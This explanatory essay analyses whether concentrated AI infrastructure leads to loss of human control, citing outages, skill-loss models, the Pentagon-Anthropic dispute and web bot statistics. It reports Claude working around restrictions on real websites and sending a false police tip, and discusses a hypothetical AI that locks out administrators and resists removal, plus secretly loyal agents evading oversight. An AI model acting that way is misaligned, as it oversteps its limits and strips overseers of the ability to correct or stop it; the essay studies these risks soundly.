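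On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted websites and apps around the world. According to Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two copies of an automated program that maintains address records fell out of sync and emptied the record that other software used to find a major database service in Virginia. The program couldn't repair the record, so engineers restored it by hand. The database service recovered in about three hours, but clearing the problems that had spread to other services took more than half a day. Amazon switched off the program worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

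Cloudflare, the largest host of popular websites in almost every country, had its own outage on 18 November. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) traces it to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare sends to all its machines. The file was too big for the software that handles web traffic, so the software crashed. The engineers first suspected an attack. After finding the cause, they stopped distributing the file and restored an older version. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the outage began, and everything was working after just under six.

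Each outage was large because so many organisations depended on one company. But the companies' engineers found the faults, overruled the automation and restored service within a day. Neither outage resulted from a decision by an AI system. The oversized Cloudflare file did supply data to a machine-learning model that estimates whether a visitor is a bot, but the file's size caused the crash, not the model's estimates. So the outages are good examples of concentration without loss of control, but they don't show what would happen if AI agents made most of the decisions.

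The best recent example of the opposite combination comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

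The websites belonged to separate organisations and Claude didn't run any of them, so nobody would call this concentrated control of the web. But the case fits the low-concentration row only loosely, because one company's models took all the actions. An analyst who counted developers as the controllers might put it in the other row.

The incidents are also far from full loss of control. Anthropic could still cut off the models' access, so they don't meet the definition in either edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. They are deviations on the scale used by Stix and colleagues, as is the disputed Amazon outage involving the coding agent Kiro. The Anthropic incidents may count as loss of control under a literal reading of the EU's Code, because Anthropic had failed to direct its models reliably. They also come close to the general definition used by Uuk and colleagues, but not to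 the power-seeking kind that their review examines.

The slow response to one incident is more worrying than the size of the incidents. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a police website in Philadelphia, and Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An off-switch is useless until somebody knows there is a reason to use it. For those two months, people could have corrected the problem but didn't, and a more harmful action could have done a lot of damage in that time.

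Computer viruses come closer to a lasting loss of control without concentration. Bengio notes that viruses have long been able to spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly, yet the internet hasn't collapsed. Nobody can recall a virus once it has spread to thousands of unrelated computers, but no single virus controls much. So even a real loss of control needn't be a catastrophe, and how serious it is depends partly on how much the system controls.

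The most dangerous combination is hypothetical so far. In a 2025 scenario by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues use this scenario as an example of bounded loss of control.

Concentration and loss of control also need different remedies. Splitting one company into five equal ones lowers the HHI from 10,000 to 2,000, but administrators who were locked out before the split would still be locked out, and would have five systems to recover instead of one. Installing a reliable off-switch without splitting the company solves that problem but leaves the HHI at 10,000.

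### A few people with obedient AI

The table refers to "people" as a single group, but during the Cloudflare outage some people had control and others didn't. Cloudflare's engineers could correct the problem. Most customers couldn't log in to the control panel where they manage their websites, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had also failed, and many couldn't move their sites elsewhere.

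This matters much more if the people in control mean harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. Even dictators have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the state, and these people could refuse. If AI systems can do the same work, a leader no longer needs soldiers and officials to cooperate.

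Davidson and colleagues identify three main dangers. Leaders of a government or company could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people later use, perhaps in the army. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

In each case the AI does what somebody wants, so it isn't outside "anyone's" control. A leader with a perfectly obedient AI workforce might even get full marks on a test of human control. Yet everyone else would be unable to direct or stop the systems that govern their lives, much as if the AI had taken over by itself.

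The same problem could arise on a smaller scale with the booking servers. Suppose one company runs them all, and its chief executive orders the agents to turn away patients of a rival insurer, which they do at once. The chief executive can reverse the order with a single command, but the clinics and patients can't. An inspector who tested the off-switch would find that it worked. Checking who belongs to the decisive coalitions wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the only minimal coalition is one human. The HHI would show that one company had all the control, but it would have been just as high the day before, when the company treated everybody fairly.

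So the outages and the coup belong in the same cell of the table, where concentration is high and people can correct the systems. To tell them apart, an analyst has to record who can make corrections and whether anyone can overrule those people. A regulator, court or board of directors that could reverse the chief executive's order would make a big difference to the patients without changing the company's share of the servers.

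Secret loyalties are harder to classify because the answer depends on whose view we take. If an engineer has secretly trained the agents to obey only him, he controls them. His employer has lost control, and would see agents that hide their behaviour and evade oversight. Bengio includes a similar case under active loss of control, in which someone deliberately designs or instructs an AI system to undermine human control. But in Bengio's cases that person also gives up control, by telling the system to ignore later requests. The engineer keeps control, so his case is a theft of control rather than a loss of human control.

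Uuk and colleagues point out that giving an AI system's developer more control can leave its users with less, because a system that follows its developer's intentions closely may refuse a user's instructions. Sometimes this is desirable, as when a system protects the public by refusing to help with a coup. But a system that can refuse a coup plotter might also wrongly refuse an administrator who needs to shut it down. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk that nobody controls it, but it can let a few people do more with it.

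### Passive loss of control

The distinction between concentration and loss of control is clear when an AI system actively resists people, but less clear when the loss of control is passive. Suppose that over ten years every clinic hands its server to agents from the same company. The agents never resist, and each manager can still cancel the account. But nobody at the clinics remembers how to run a server, the agents make too many changes for anyone to check, and no other company offers the service. In practice, the managers can't correct the agents. The lack of another supplier is evidence of concentration, and it is also part of the reason people have lost control.

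There is evidence for some of this. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. But this is a modest effect in one kind of work, and they call the idea that such effects could add up across society highly speculative.

One could argue that the distinction should be dropped. If a clinic can't correct its AI agent, it makes no difference to the clinic whether the agent resists correction or the clinic has no alternative to switch to. It may also be impossible to tell when control was lost, which is why Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem". Without a known starting point, loss of control is difficult to separate from the concentration that grew alongside it.

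The definitions also look tidier than they should because they leave out difficult cases. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, and Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss of control. These limits are sensible for a single study. But if people are more likely to lose influence step by step, as in the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, the excluded cases matter most.

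A critic could argue that loss of human control is just the extreme case of concentration, and replace both ideas with a single scale, the number of people who can change what the AI systems do. At one end, thousands of clinics can each correct their own agent. Further along, only the staff of one company can correct the agents, and then only its chief executive. At the far end, nobody can.

The scale describes the coup better than the two-by-two table does, but it counts the people who can make corrections, and concentration doesn't measure that. Suppose a thousand clinics each have a different agent, built by a different company, and no clinic has anyone who could run the server without the agent or judge its work. If the companies don't check the agents either, nobody can correct them, yet the HHI is only 10. A single national provider whose engineers check the agents' work and can take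 over at any time has an HHI of 10,000. Concentration is higher in the case where people have more control, so loss of control can't be the limit of concentration.

Competition could even cause passive loss of control. Bengio observes that companies may delegate more to AI than they otherwise would, to keep up with their rivals. A thousand small hosting companies could all stop checking their agents because checking is slow and expensive, and any company that kept checking would lose customers. Breaking up large firms wouldn't prevent this, and might increase the competitive pressure.

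It therefore seems better to keep the distinction, even though the same clinics can have both problems. One way to tell the problems apart is to suppose that a second, equally good supplier entered the market tomorrow. If the clinics could then move their servers and get the service they wanted, their main problem was dependence on one company. If their managers still couldn't tell whether either supplier's agents were working properly, or couldn't do anything about it if they weren't, the clinics had lost control as well. In the ten-year example, the managers could switch to the new supplier, but they wouldn't know whether they should.

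## Whether concentration leads to loss of control

In the ten-year example, the clinics came to depend on one company and also lost control of its agents, but that doesn't prove that concentration caused the loss of control. The case for a causal link has four premises:

1. Competition pushes organisations to hand decisions to AI systems.
2. Those decisions collect in a few systems.
3. The organisations come to depend on the systems so heavily that they can't afford to withdraw.
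4. Authority that people can't use in practice is no longer control, even if they keep every legal right and every off-switch.

Different authors defend different parts of this argument, and several leave out concentration.

### Accounts that work without concentration

The best-known account is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI system seeks power, because AI becomes more competitive than people in almost every role.

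In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the core claims of the gradual disempowerment argument. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. According to this argument, AI weakens the second reason. A state that gets its revenue by taxing AI profits, for example, has less need to keep its citizens content. The loss of human influence also spreads, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.

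None of this requires the number of AI systems to be small. Mowshowitz, who supports the argument, applies it to a fully decentralised world in which everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its user. In that world, companies that keep people involved in decisions lose to companies that don't, so people are still excluded. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* is similar and also doesn't depend on the number of systems. In it, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people give it most of them, and it gains others by manipulating situations.

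Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, explain loss of control mainly through dependence on AI. In their account, firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind. AI-run operations then become so fast that only more AI can keep up, people lose the skills to take over, and switching the systems off would cut off their livelihoods. The pressure to rely on AI again comes from competition, so this account also applies when there are many competing systems.

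*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the views of 272 experts, includes a scenario in which concentration matters more. One anonymous participant imagined people delegating key decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, which would weaken people's critical thinking and give the owners more influence. But control would move from the users to the owners, which is closer to a few people having obedient AI than to nobody being able to correct the systems.

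*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how various AI failures could become catastrophes. It says that concentration doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that neither concentrating access to AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe. So concentration doesn't seem necessary for a loss of control, but it could still make one more likely or harder to reverse.

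### Whether competition forces organisations to delegate

AI may be cheaper than people for routine work, but somebody has to check it when mistakes are serious. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that the cost of rigorous monitoring can make people the cheaper option for high-consequence tasks. Suppose a technician charges $20 to change a clinic's database, while an agent costs $1 and properly checking its work costs $25. Using the agent then costs $26 in total, so the technician is cheaper.

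A competitor could skip the check and pay only $1. Whether this makes sense depends on who pays for mistakes. If one unchecked change in a thousand destroys records worth $50,000, the expected loss is $50 per change, and a competitor that covers its own losses should hire the technician too. If patients bear most of the loss, the competitor can undercut everyone who checks. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly list liability among the things that can stop competition from reducing safety.

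The pressure to delegate is therefore likely to be strong for routine decisions and for decisions where someone else bears the damage. Courts and regulators can weaken it in other cases, but only if they can trace the damage to the company that skipped the check.

Delegation may also begin while people are still involved in the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If these teams win because they are faster, even when their output departs from what their human members value, AI could gain influence while records still show people making the decisions.

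### Why decisions might collect in a few systems

A clinic has reasons to choose the same supplier as its neighbours, since it can then hire staff who already know the product and share tools with other clinics. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts an equation from earlier work on how technologies become locked in:

U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n

U is the benefit to one user when a share n of the others has adopted the same approach. P is the quality of the results, C is the effort required, and r is the extra benefit from other people's adoption. The paper assumes that P falls as adoption grows, because errors spread undetected.

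Suppose C is 1, r is 0.5, and quality falls from 0.9 when nobody has adopted the approach to 0.7 when everyone has. The benefit to each user still rises from 0.9 to 1.2, so newcomers have more reason to join as adoption grows, even though the results get worse.

The paper applies this equation to delegation in general, not to the choice of a supplier. It fits that choice at least as well, since r measures the reward for copying the majority. But r could be small if all suppliers' agents use the same standard tools and clinics can move their records easily, because a clinic then gains little by choosing what its neighbours chose. The second premise therefore depends on the market, and the figures on clouds, models and chips show that it holds better in some than in others.

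### Dependence and skill

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a society that depends on AI to one that depends on its power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But the harm a shutdown would cause doesn't show that people have lost control. People have depended on electricity for generations without losing control of it, and a country that can't switch off its grid can still replace the managers, regulate the prices and decide which hospitals get power first.

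One reply is that an agent running booking servers, unlike an electricity supply, makes decisions, and somebody has to understand them well enough to correct them. If depending on the agent also makes people lose that understanding, they can no longer change what it does, even while it keeps running. The argument then relies more on this loss of skill than on the harm a shutdown would cause.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model how one person's skill could disappear. The person's skill θ and the AI's skill θₐ are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of tasks the person delegates:

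Rate of change of skill = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

Rate of change of delegation = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, practice raises skill and delegation lowers it, and Δ sets how strongly unused skill fades. In the second, delegation rises whenever the person makes larger errors than the AI, and κ sets how quickly habits adjust.

In the model, a person settles into one of two stable states, depending on where they start: fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. With Huang and Vishnoi's default values (θₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2), someone exactly as skilled as the AI ends up unskilled if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If both have a skill of 0.8 instead, the threshold falls to a ninth. Huang and Vishnoi prove more generally that improving the AI never shrinks the range of starting points that lead to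 lost skill, and can enlarge it.

The result changes if a rule fixes how much people delegate. With the same Δ, someone who always delegates a third of the tasks settles at a skill of 0.5, and someone who always delegates a tenth settles at about 0.82. A clinic could require its technicians to do a set share of the maintenance by hand.

Huang and Vishnoi designed the model to show general patterns rather than to predict real behaviour. It assumes that a person who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect and overtakes the AI. If the AI were better than any person could become, delegation would rise from every starting point. Everyone would lose the skill, and the quality of the work would show no lasting sign of the loss.

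These equations don't include concentration, but it might make the loss harder to repair, because skilled people at other organisations could help only if some of those organisations hadn't delegated the same work.

### A withdrawal in practice

The US military's break with Anthropic in 2026 is a rare test of whether a large organisation can withdraw from an AI supplier. Anthropic had refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses. A few days later, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems,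 although three competitors were in unclassified ones.

In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, with a six-month phase-out. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old model takes much longer. Some users stalled and others prepared to return to Claude if the dispute ended, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Recertifying the affected systems could also take months.

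Alternatives to Anthropic appeared once the Pentagon wanted them. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes generals and investors contacting small defence AI companies. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (Jeong, 2026), a South Korean news report citing the BBC, says that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of several systems, but had stopped using it by early October. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expanded its work with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

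Concentration probably made this withdrawal harder, because the classified systems had no second model ready. But the military completed it about seven months after the March decision, which counts against the claim that dependence makes withdrawal impractical. Several suppliers and a tested transition plan would presumably have made the withdrawal faster. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transitions for the same reason.

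The case is much less informative about dependence on AI itself. The Pentagon replaced one company's AI with other companies' AI, and nobody had to show that analysts could do the work without AI. The equivalent for a clinic would be switching to another company's agent, which wouldn't restore a technician's forgotten skills.

The resistance to withdrawal came from people who wanted to keep the tool, and dependence on it gave leverage to a company rather than to an AI system. The Pentagon, quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The dispute was about which people should decide how the military uses AI.

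### Whether unused authority is still control

People who leave decisions to AI may still be in control, just as a board that never dismisses a good chief executive still controls the company. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may simply be getting more done. A commenter on the post compares this to using a musical instrument, which lets a composer create music that the voice alone couldn't produce. *Who's in Charge?* likewise says that deferring to an AI isn't necessarily a problem.

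By this reasoning, a clinic that lets an agent run its server may have more control over what it cares about, which is whether patients can book appointments. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales treats the growth of AI power and the loss of human power as separate claims. He mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power, then asks whether people would lose theirs.

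The fourth premise survives this objection if it covers only authority that people couldn't use when they needed to. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice". In their analysis, an organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access to a system, yet have no workable way to do without that system.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) separates rational delegation from a form of dependence that it calls preference inversion, which requires that a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task to the required standard, and denies or plays down the loss. A manager who knows that he has forgotten how to run the server, and accepts this in return for better service, is therefore delegating rationally. That seems a fair judgement of the manager, but it is the wrong test for control. Only the loss of ability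 matters for control, because the manager's honesty about it doesn't help the clinic when it needs to take over.

The economist Tyler Cowen objects to the idea of losing control, asking in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He expects AI systems to check one another rather than unite against people. Mowshowitz answers that no single group was ever in charge, but social systems needed people's cooperation, so people could eventually change the systems that failed them. He adds that the argument for loss of control doesn't require AI systems to collude, and that checks among AI systems might not protect people, just as checks and balances among humans don't keep monkeys alive.

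Mowshowitz's answer depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. AI systems could run every server in a country while the economy still relied on nurses and the government on votes. AI control of digital infrastructure would then be one part of gradual disempowerment, and people could use their remaining influence to take back the infrastructure.

The gradual accounts are also weak on whether people would try to resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises two of them, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for counting only the feedback that makes the problem worse. Both describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas Jedlička expects AI to provoke political movements and open conflict, which could stop or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect the economic pressure to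 spread into politics and culture and make resistance hard to organise. Historical analogies can't settle this, because earlier protesters could usually withhold labour that somebody needed, and a strike achieves little if AI has replaced that labour.

### Whether a few suppliers are easier to supervise

Concentration might even help people keep control, because fewer suppliers are easier to oversee. A team of fifty inspectors could assign ten to each of five suppliers, but with 5,000 suppliers, each inspector would have to watch a hundred.

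The case is strongest for accidents and misuse that one supplier alone could cause. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single person who releases a capable AI agent without safeguards could cause a loss of control. If each of n suppliers independently has a probability q of allowing such a release in a given year, then:

Probability of at least one release = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1%, the probability is about 0.5% with five suppliers and over 99% with 5,000. This assumes that small suppliers are as careful as large ones and have equally dangerous systems, but they may pose more or less risk. Still, the calculation explains why Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips and keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, much as they already restrict access to nuclear material.

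Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a single government-led project to monopolise advanced AI, because rival countries might attack it and because its race to superintelligence could end in a loss of control. They want several powers to restrain one another while keeping the most dangerous systems from spreading more widely.

Supervisors also need to be able to act on what they find. A regulator can order a supplier that is running unsafe agents to stop. The order stops 0.1% of the booking servers if there are 1,000 equal suppliers, and 20% if there are five. A large supplier's faults are therefore easier to find but more disruptive to correct, and the supplier knows this when it negotiates with the regulator. The advantage of having few suppliers depends on whether someone else is ready to take over their work.

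### What evidence would tell the sides apart

The competing explanations make different predictions about how hard it is for people to take over or correct an AI system's work. Researchers could measure how this difficulty changes when the AI share of decisions rises while concentration stays the same, and vice versa.

| Explanation | AI share rises, concentration constant | Concentration rises, AI share constant |
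|---|---|---|
| Concentration causes loss of control | Little change | Correction gets harder |
| Competition and delegation cause it, whatever the number of systems | Correction gets harder | Little change |
| Dependence on AI is like dependence on electricity | Little change | Little change |
| A few suppliers are easier to supervise | No clear prediction | Correction gets easier |

More than one explanation could be partly right. The AI share and concentration may grow together, which would make it hard to separate their effects. A merger between two suppliers would help separate them, because it raises concentration immediately without changing how many decisions AI makes. Researchers could compare how quickly the suppliers' customers fixed serious faults before and after the merger. Because the agents keep changing, they would also need to compare these customers with similar ones whose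 suppliers hadn't merged.

Detecting a gradual loss of control requires records over many years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, and suggests that long-term studies might then detect it before the worst effects occur. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed ways to measure human influence.

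The forum post on measuring disempowerment suggests interviewing users, checking whether they can predict what a system will do, and planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. A commenter points out that tests with planted errors would miss institutional failures, such as when a company spots a problem but doesn't act on it for fear of liability. Researchers would therefore also need to follow real faults from discovery to repair.

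Records of organisations withdrawing from an AI supplier should separate those that moved to another supplier from those that returned the work to people. If switching suppliers stays easy but almost nobody can return the work to people, competition is protecting customers from any one supplier's prices and failures while dependence on AI continues to grow. If organisations with many suppliers regularly manage both kinds of withdrawal, and those with one supplier manage neither, the case that concentration leads to loss of control becomes much stronger.

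## How much infrastructure AI systems already run

How easily an organisation could stop using AI depends partly on how much of its infrastructure AI already runs. There are no published figures for the share that AI controls, so estimates have to rely on substitutes, such as telecoms operators' autonomy grades, security companies' counts of automated website visits, and a few software companies' reports of how much of their code or traffic comes from AI. Most of these figures come from firms that sell automation or protection against bots.

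### Grading telecoms networks

A telecoms operator's equipment can produce more alarms in a day than its control room can read (Telecoms Tech News, 2026), so operators have been handing the work to software in stages. The industry association TM Forum grades their progress from Level 0 to Level 5, based on whether people or "the system" perform five functions: awareness, analysis, decision, execution and intent.

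Suppose a mobile mast starts dropping calls. Awareness means noticing the problem, analysis means working out the cause, decision means choosing a remedy, and execution means applying it. Intent is the goal these steps serve, such as putting call quality ahead of saving electricity.

At Level 0 people run the network by hand, with some software to help them monitor it. At Level 1 software carries out repetitive steps that staff set up in advance. At Level 2 it can run certain parts of the network under set conditions, and at Level 3 it can also sense changes as they happen and adjust to them. At Level 4 the system handles awareness, analysis, decision and execution, while people still share in setting the intent. The system sets its own intent only at Level 5. On the five grades of control, a Level 4 system decides and executes, and a Level 5 system also sets the objective.

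"The system" in TM Forum's levels can be AI or software that follows fixed rules, as much of the software in a telecoms network does. The description of Level 4 mentions AI modelling, but the levels don't separate the two. A high level therefore shows that people make few of the decisions, but not what share of them AI makes.

### What a Level 4 certificate covers

TM Forum's definition of Level 4 applies to "select scenarios", and only Level 5 applies to "all scenarios". A scenario is one type of operation in one part of the network, such as fault management on radio masts. An operator that wants a certificate picks a scenario, and the assessment covers only that scenario.

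NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, and its supplier Ericsson earned the country's first Level 4 validation in June 2026. It covers quality control for a single service on the part of the network that reaches homes by radio. The task is to deal with atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and worsens connections.

According to Ericsson, an AI agent turns general goals into tasks, predicts when the service will get worse, and finds the cause. It then generates a fix, applies it, and can reverse it automatically. The assessors gave the system the top mark in all eight areas they checked.

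The agent's output determines how the radio network responds to the weather, so the agent does have some control. But Ericsson says it works without human intervention "in the standard operational flow", which excludes anything the companies count as non-standard. The certificate also doesn't cover how NBN Co repairs its cables, connects new customers or decides where to build.

If an operator has ten types of operation in each of five parts of its network, it has 50 scenarios, and one certificate covers only 2% of them. In June 2026 TM Forum reported 40 validations at 17 operators, an average of about 2.4 per operator. Nobody has published the total number of scenarios at these operators, so we can't calculate what share of them the 40 validations cover.

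### Why estimates of network autonomy disagree

Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026) reports that 21% of respondents to a TM Forum survey put their company as a whole, rather than a single scenario, at Level 3 or above, up from 19% the year before. The survey covered 125 people in 80 companies, so some companies were counted more than once. Two percentage points is only two or three people in a sample that size, so the increase may not be real.

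The consultancy Accenture found that 79% of operators are still at Level 0 or 1. If Accenture is right, no more than about a fifth of operators can be at Level 2 or above, whereas TM Forum puts most operators between Levels 2 and 3. Accenture's 79% and TM Forum's 21% add up to 100% only by coincidence, since neither figure includes operators at Level 2.

Part of the gap could come from how each operator turns many scenarios into one grade. An operator whose four main operations are at Levels 4, 3, 1 and 0 could report its best (Level 4), its average (Level 2) or its weakest (Level 0). All three are defensible, but an operator that wants to impress investors will probably not report Level 0.

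TM Forum found in a March 2026 report that its own tool, which operators use to work out their level, is too subjective and not detailed enough. Two engineers at the same company could presumably get different answers from it. TM Forum is working on improvements.

Operators also have a reason to exaggerate. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Kailem Anderson of the software company Blue Planet said that operators publicly claim to be between Levels 3 and 4, while one extremely large North American carrier privately admits to being between Levels 1 and 2. Anderson's colleague Gabriele Di Piazza rejected the idea that a single function can be at Level 4, saying, "That's still a function you're automating." On that view, NBN Co's certificate describes a well-automated task and not a Level 4 network. However, Blue Planet sells automation software and Accenture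 sells advice on it, so both benefit if operators believe they are behind.

The forecasts are even further apart. TM Forum reports that 81% of operators are aiming for Level 4 or above by 2030, while in Accenture's study only 22% expected to get there. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a company can sincerely aim for a level it doesn't expect to reach.

A few operators report figures closer to a share of decisions. Some estimate that, with enough automation, they can resolve 95% of fault reports without human intervention. China Mobile says that reaching Level 4 in its operations centres cut the staff needed for back-office maintenance by more than 30%. T-Mobile says its autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a storm in January 2026.

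The 95% figure is the most useful of these because it has a denominator, although it reflects what operators think is possible rather than a measurement. It also counts every ticket equally. If software closes 950 of an operator's 1,000 tickets, the other 50 may include the fault that cut off a city. The research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators, found that none had removed human review of exceptions. AI may therefore make most small network decisions at the leading operators while people still handle the unusual ones, which often matter most.

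### Bots and people on the web

In June 2026, bots made 57.5% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A bot is any program that requests pages automatically, so the figure includes search engines, price checkers and hackers' scanners as well as AI.

Other estimates differ mainly because they cover different traffic. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's data on every type of request, including those for images and scripts. The French company Thales counts traffic to the applications it protects. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) counts 9.8 million visitors to websites that use Packer's own detection service. It includes only visitors that can run JavaScript, the code behind interactive pages, so it leaves out the simplest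 bots.

| Whose data | What counts as traffic | Bot share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | Requests for web pages | 57.5% | Osmonbekov |
| Cloudflare, July to September 2026 | All web requests | 35.5% | TechnologyChecker |
| Thales, 2026 report | Traffic to protected applications | 53% | Osmonbekov |
| Packer's service, November 2026 | Visitors that can run JavaScript | 44% | Packer |

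The first two rows both come from Cloudflare's network, where people still make most of the requests even though bots ask for most of the pages. When a person opens a page, the browser also fetches the pictures, fonts and scripts, while many bots take only the text. The two figures are consistent if a person makes about two and a half times as many requests per page as a bot does.

Cloudflare's own staff sometimes blur the difference between page requests and all requests. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) says that agent traffic has crossed a threshold and that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. That is true of page requests, but another Cloudflare post, *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* (Wildani and Ahmad), puts automated traffic at 32% of all requests.

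Most bots aren't AI agents. Rynne Whitnah, an AI specialist quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026), thinks much of the bot traffic Cloudflare detects is scraping and search indexing, which have been around for a long time. Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online* (2026) instead attributes the surge in bot traffic to agents that browse on people's behalf, much as people do.

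Cloudflare's figures for 2025 support Whitnah. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) separates page requests by type of visitor. On 2 December 2025, people made 47% of requests and bots with no connection to AI made 44%. AI bots averaged only 4.2% over the year. Google's crawler, which collects pages for both its search engine and AI training, made another 4.5%.

The AI part has probably grown since. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) takes its figure from the company 51Degrees, which also recorded a rise of more than 60% in visits from AI harvesting bots within a year. The 13% isn't directly comparable with Cloudflare's 4.2%, because the two companies have data on different websites and may classify bots differently.

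Classification alone can change these figures a lot. Cloudflare recently relabelled some of its past data on why AI bots visit websites. TechnologyChecker found that this raised the share of AI crawling for training models in August 2026 from 40% to 48%, although no bot had changed what it did. On 24 September, the bot share of all requests jumped by about two percentage points, with simultaneous jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects another change in classification, which seems more likely than a sudden change in behaviour across unrelated countries.

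### How many visitors are AI agents

AI systems visit websites in several ways. Crawlers collect pages in bulk, often to train models. Other bots fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. AI agents open the site in a browser, where they can click buttons, fill in forms and buy things. Agents matter most for control, since the other visitors usually only read.

The company HUMAN Security reported that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. The growth is so large partly because there was hardly any agent traffic at the start. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), a summary of the same report, says that agents made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. Over the whole year, crawlers accounted for 68%, and scrapers, which collect data such as prices for immediate use, for 32%. The report covers over a quadrillion interactions, but only on sites that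 HUMAN Security protects.

Packer found that agents were 0.2% of all visitors in November 2026, or about one in 300 after leaving out the bots. The detection service has only a few dozen customers, so the sample is small and probably not typical. A rough check with data from Microsoft Clarity, a website analytics service, supports the 0.2% figure. Clarity studied 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 websites, or about 23 per site. If the average site had 10,000 sessions a month, agents made up about 0.23% of them, and the share would be lower on busier sites.

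Agent traffic is growing quickly. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports HUMAN Security figures showing that agents sent 2.6 times as many requests in October 2026 as in September. At that monthly rate, agents would go from 0.2% of visitors to more than a third in six months. But much of October's increase came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September, and Muse can't keep growing at its launch pace for long.

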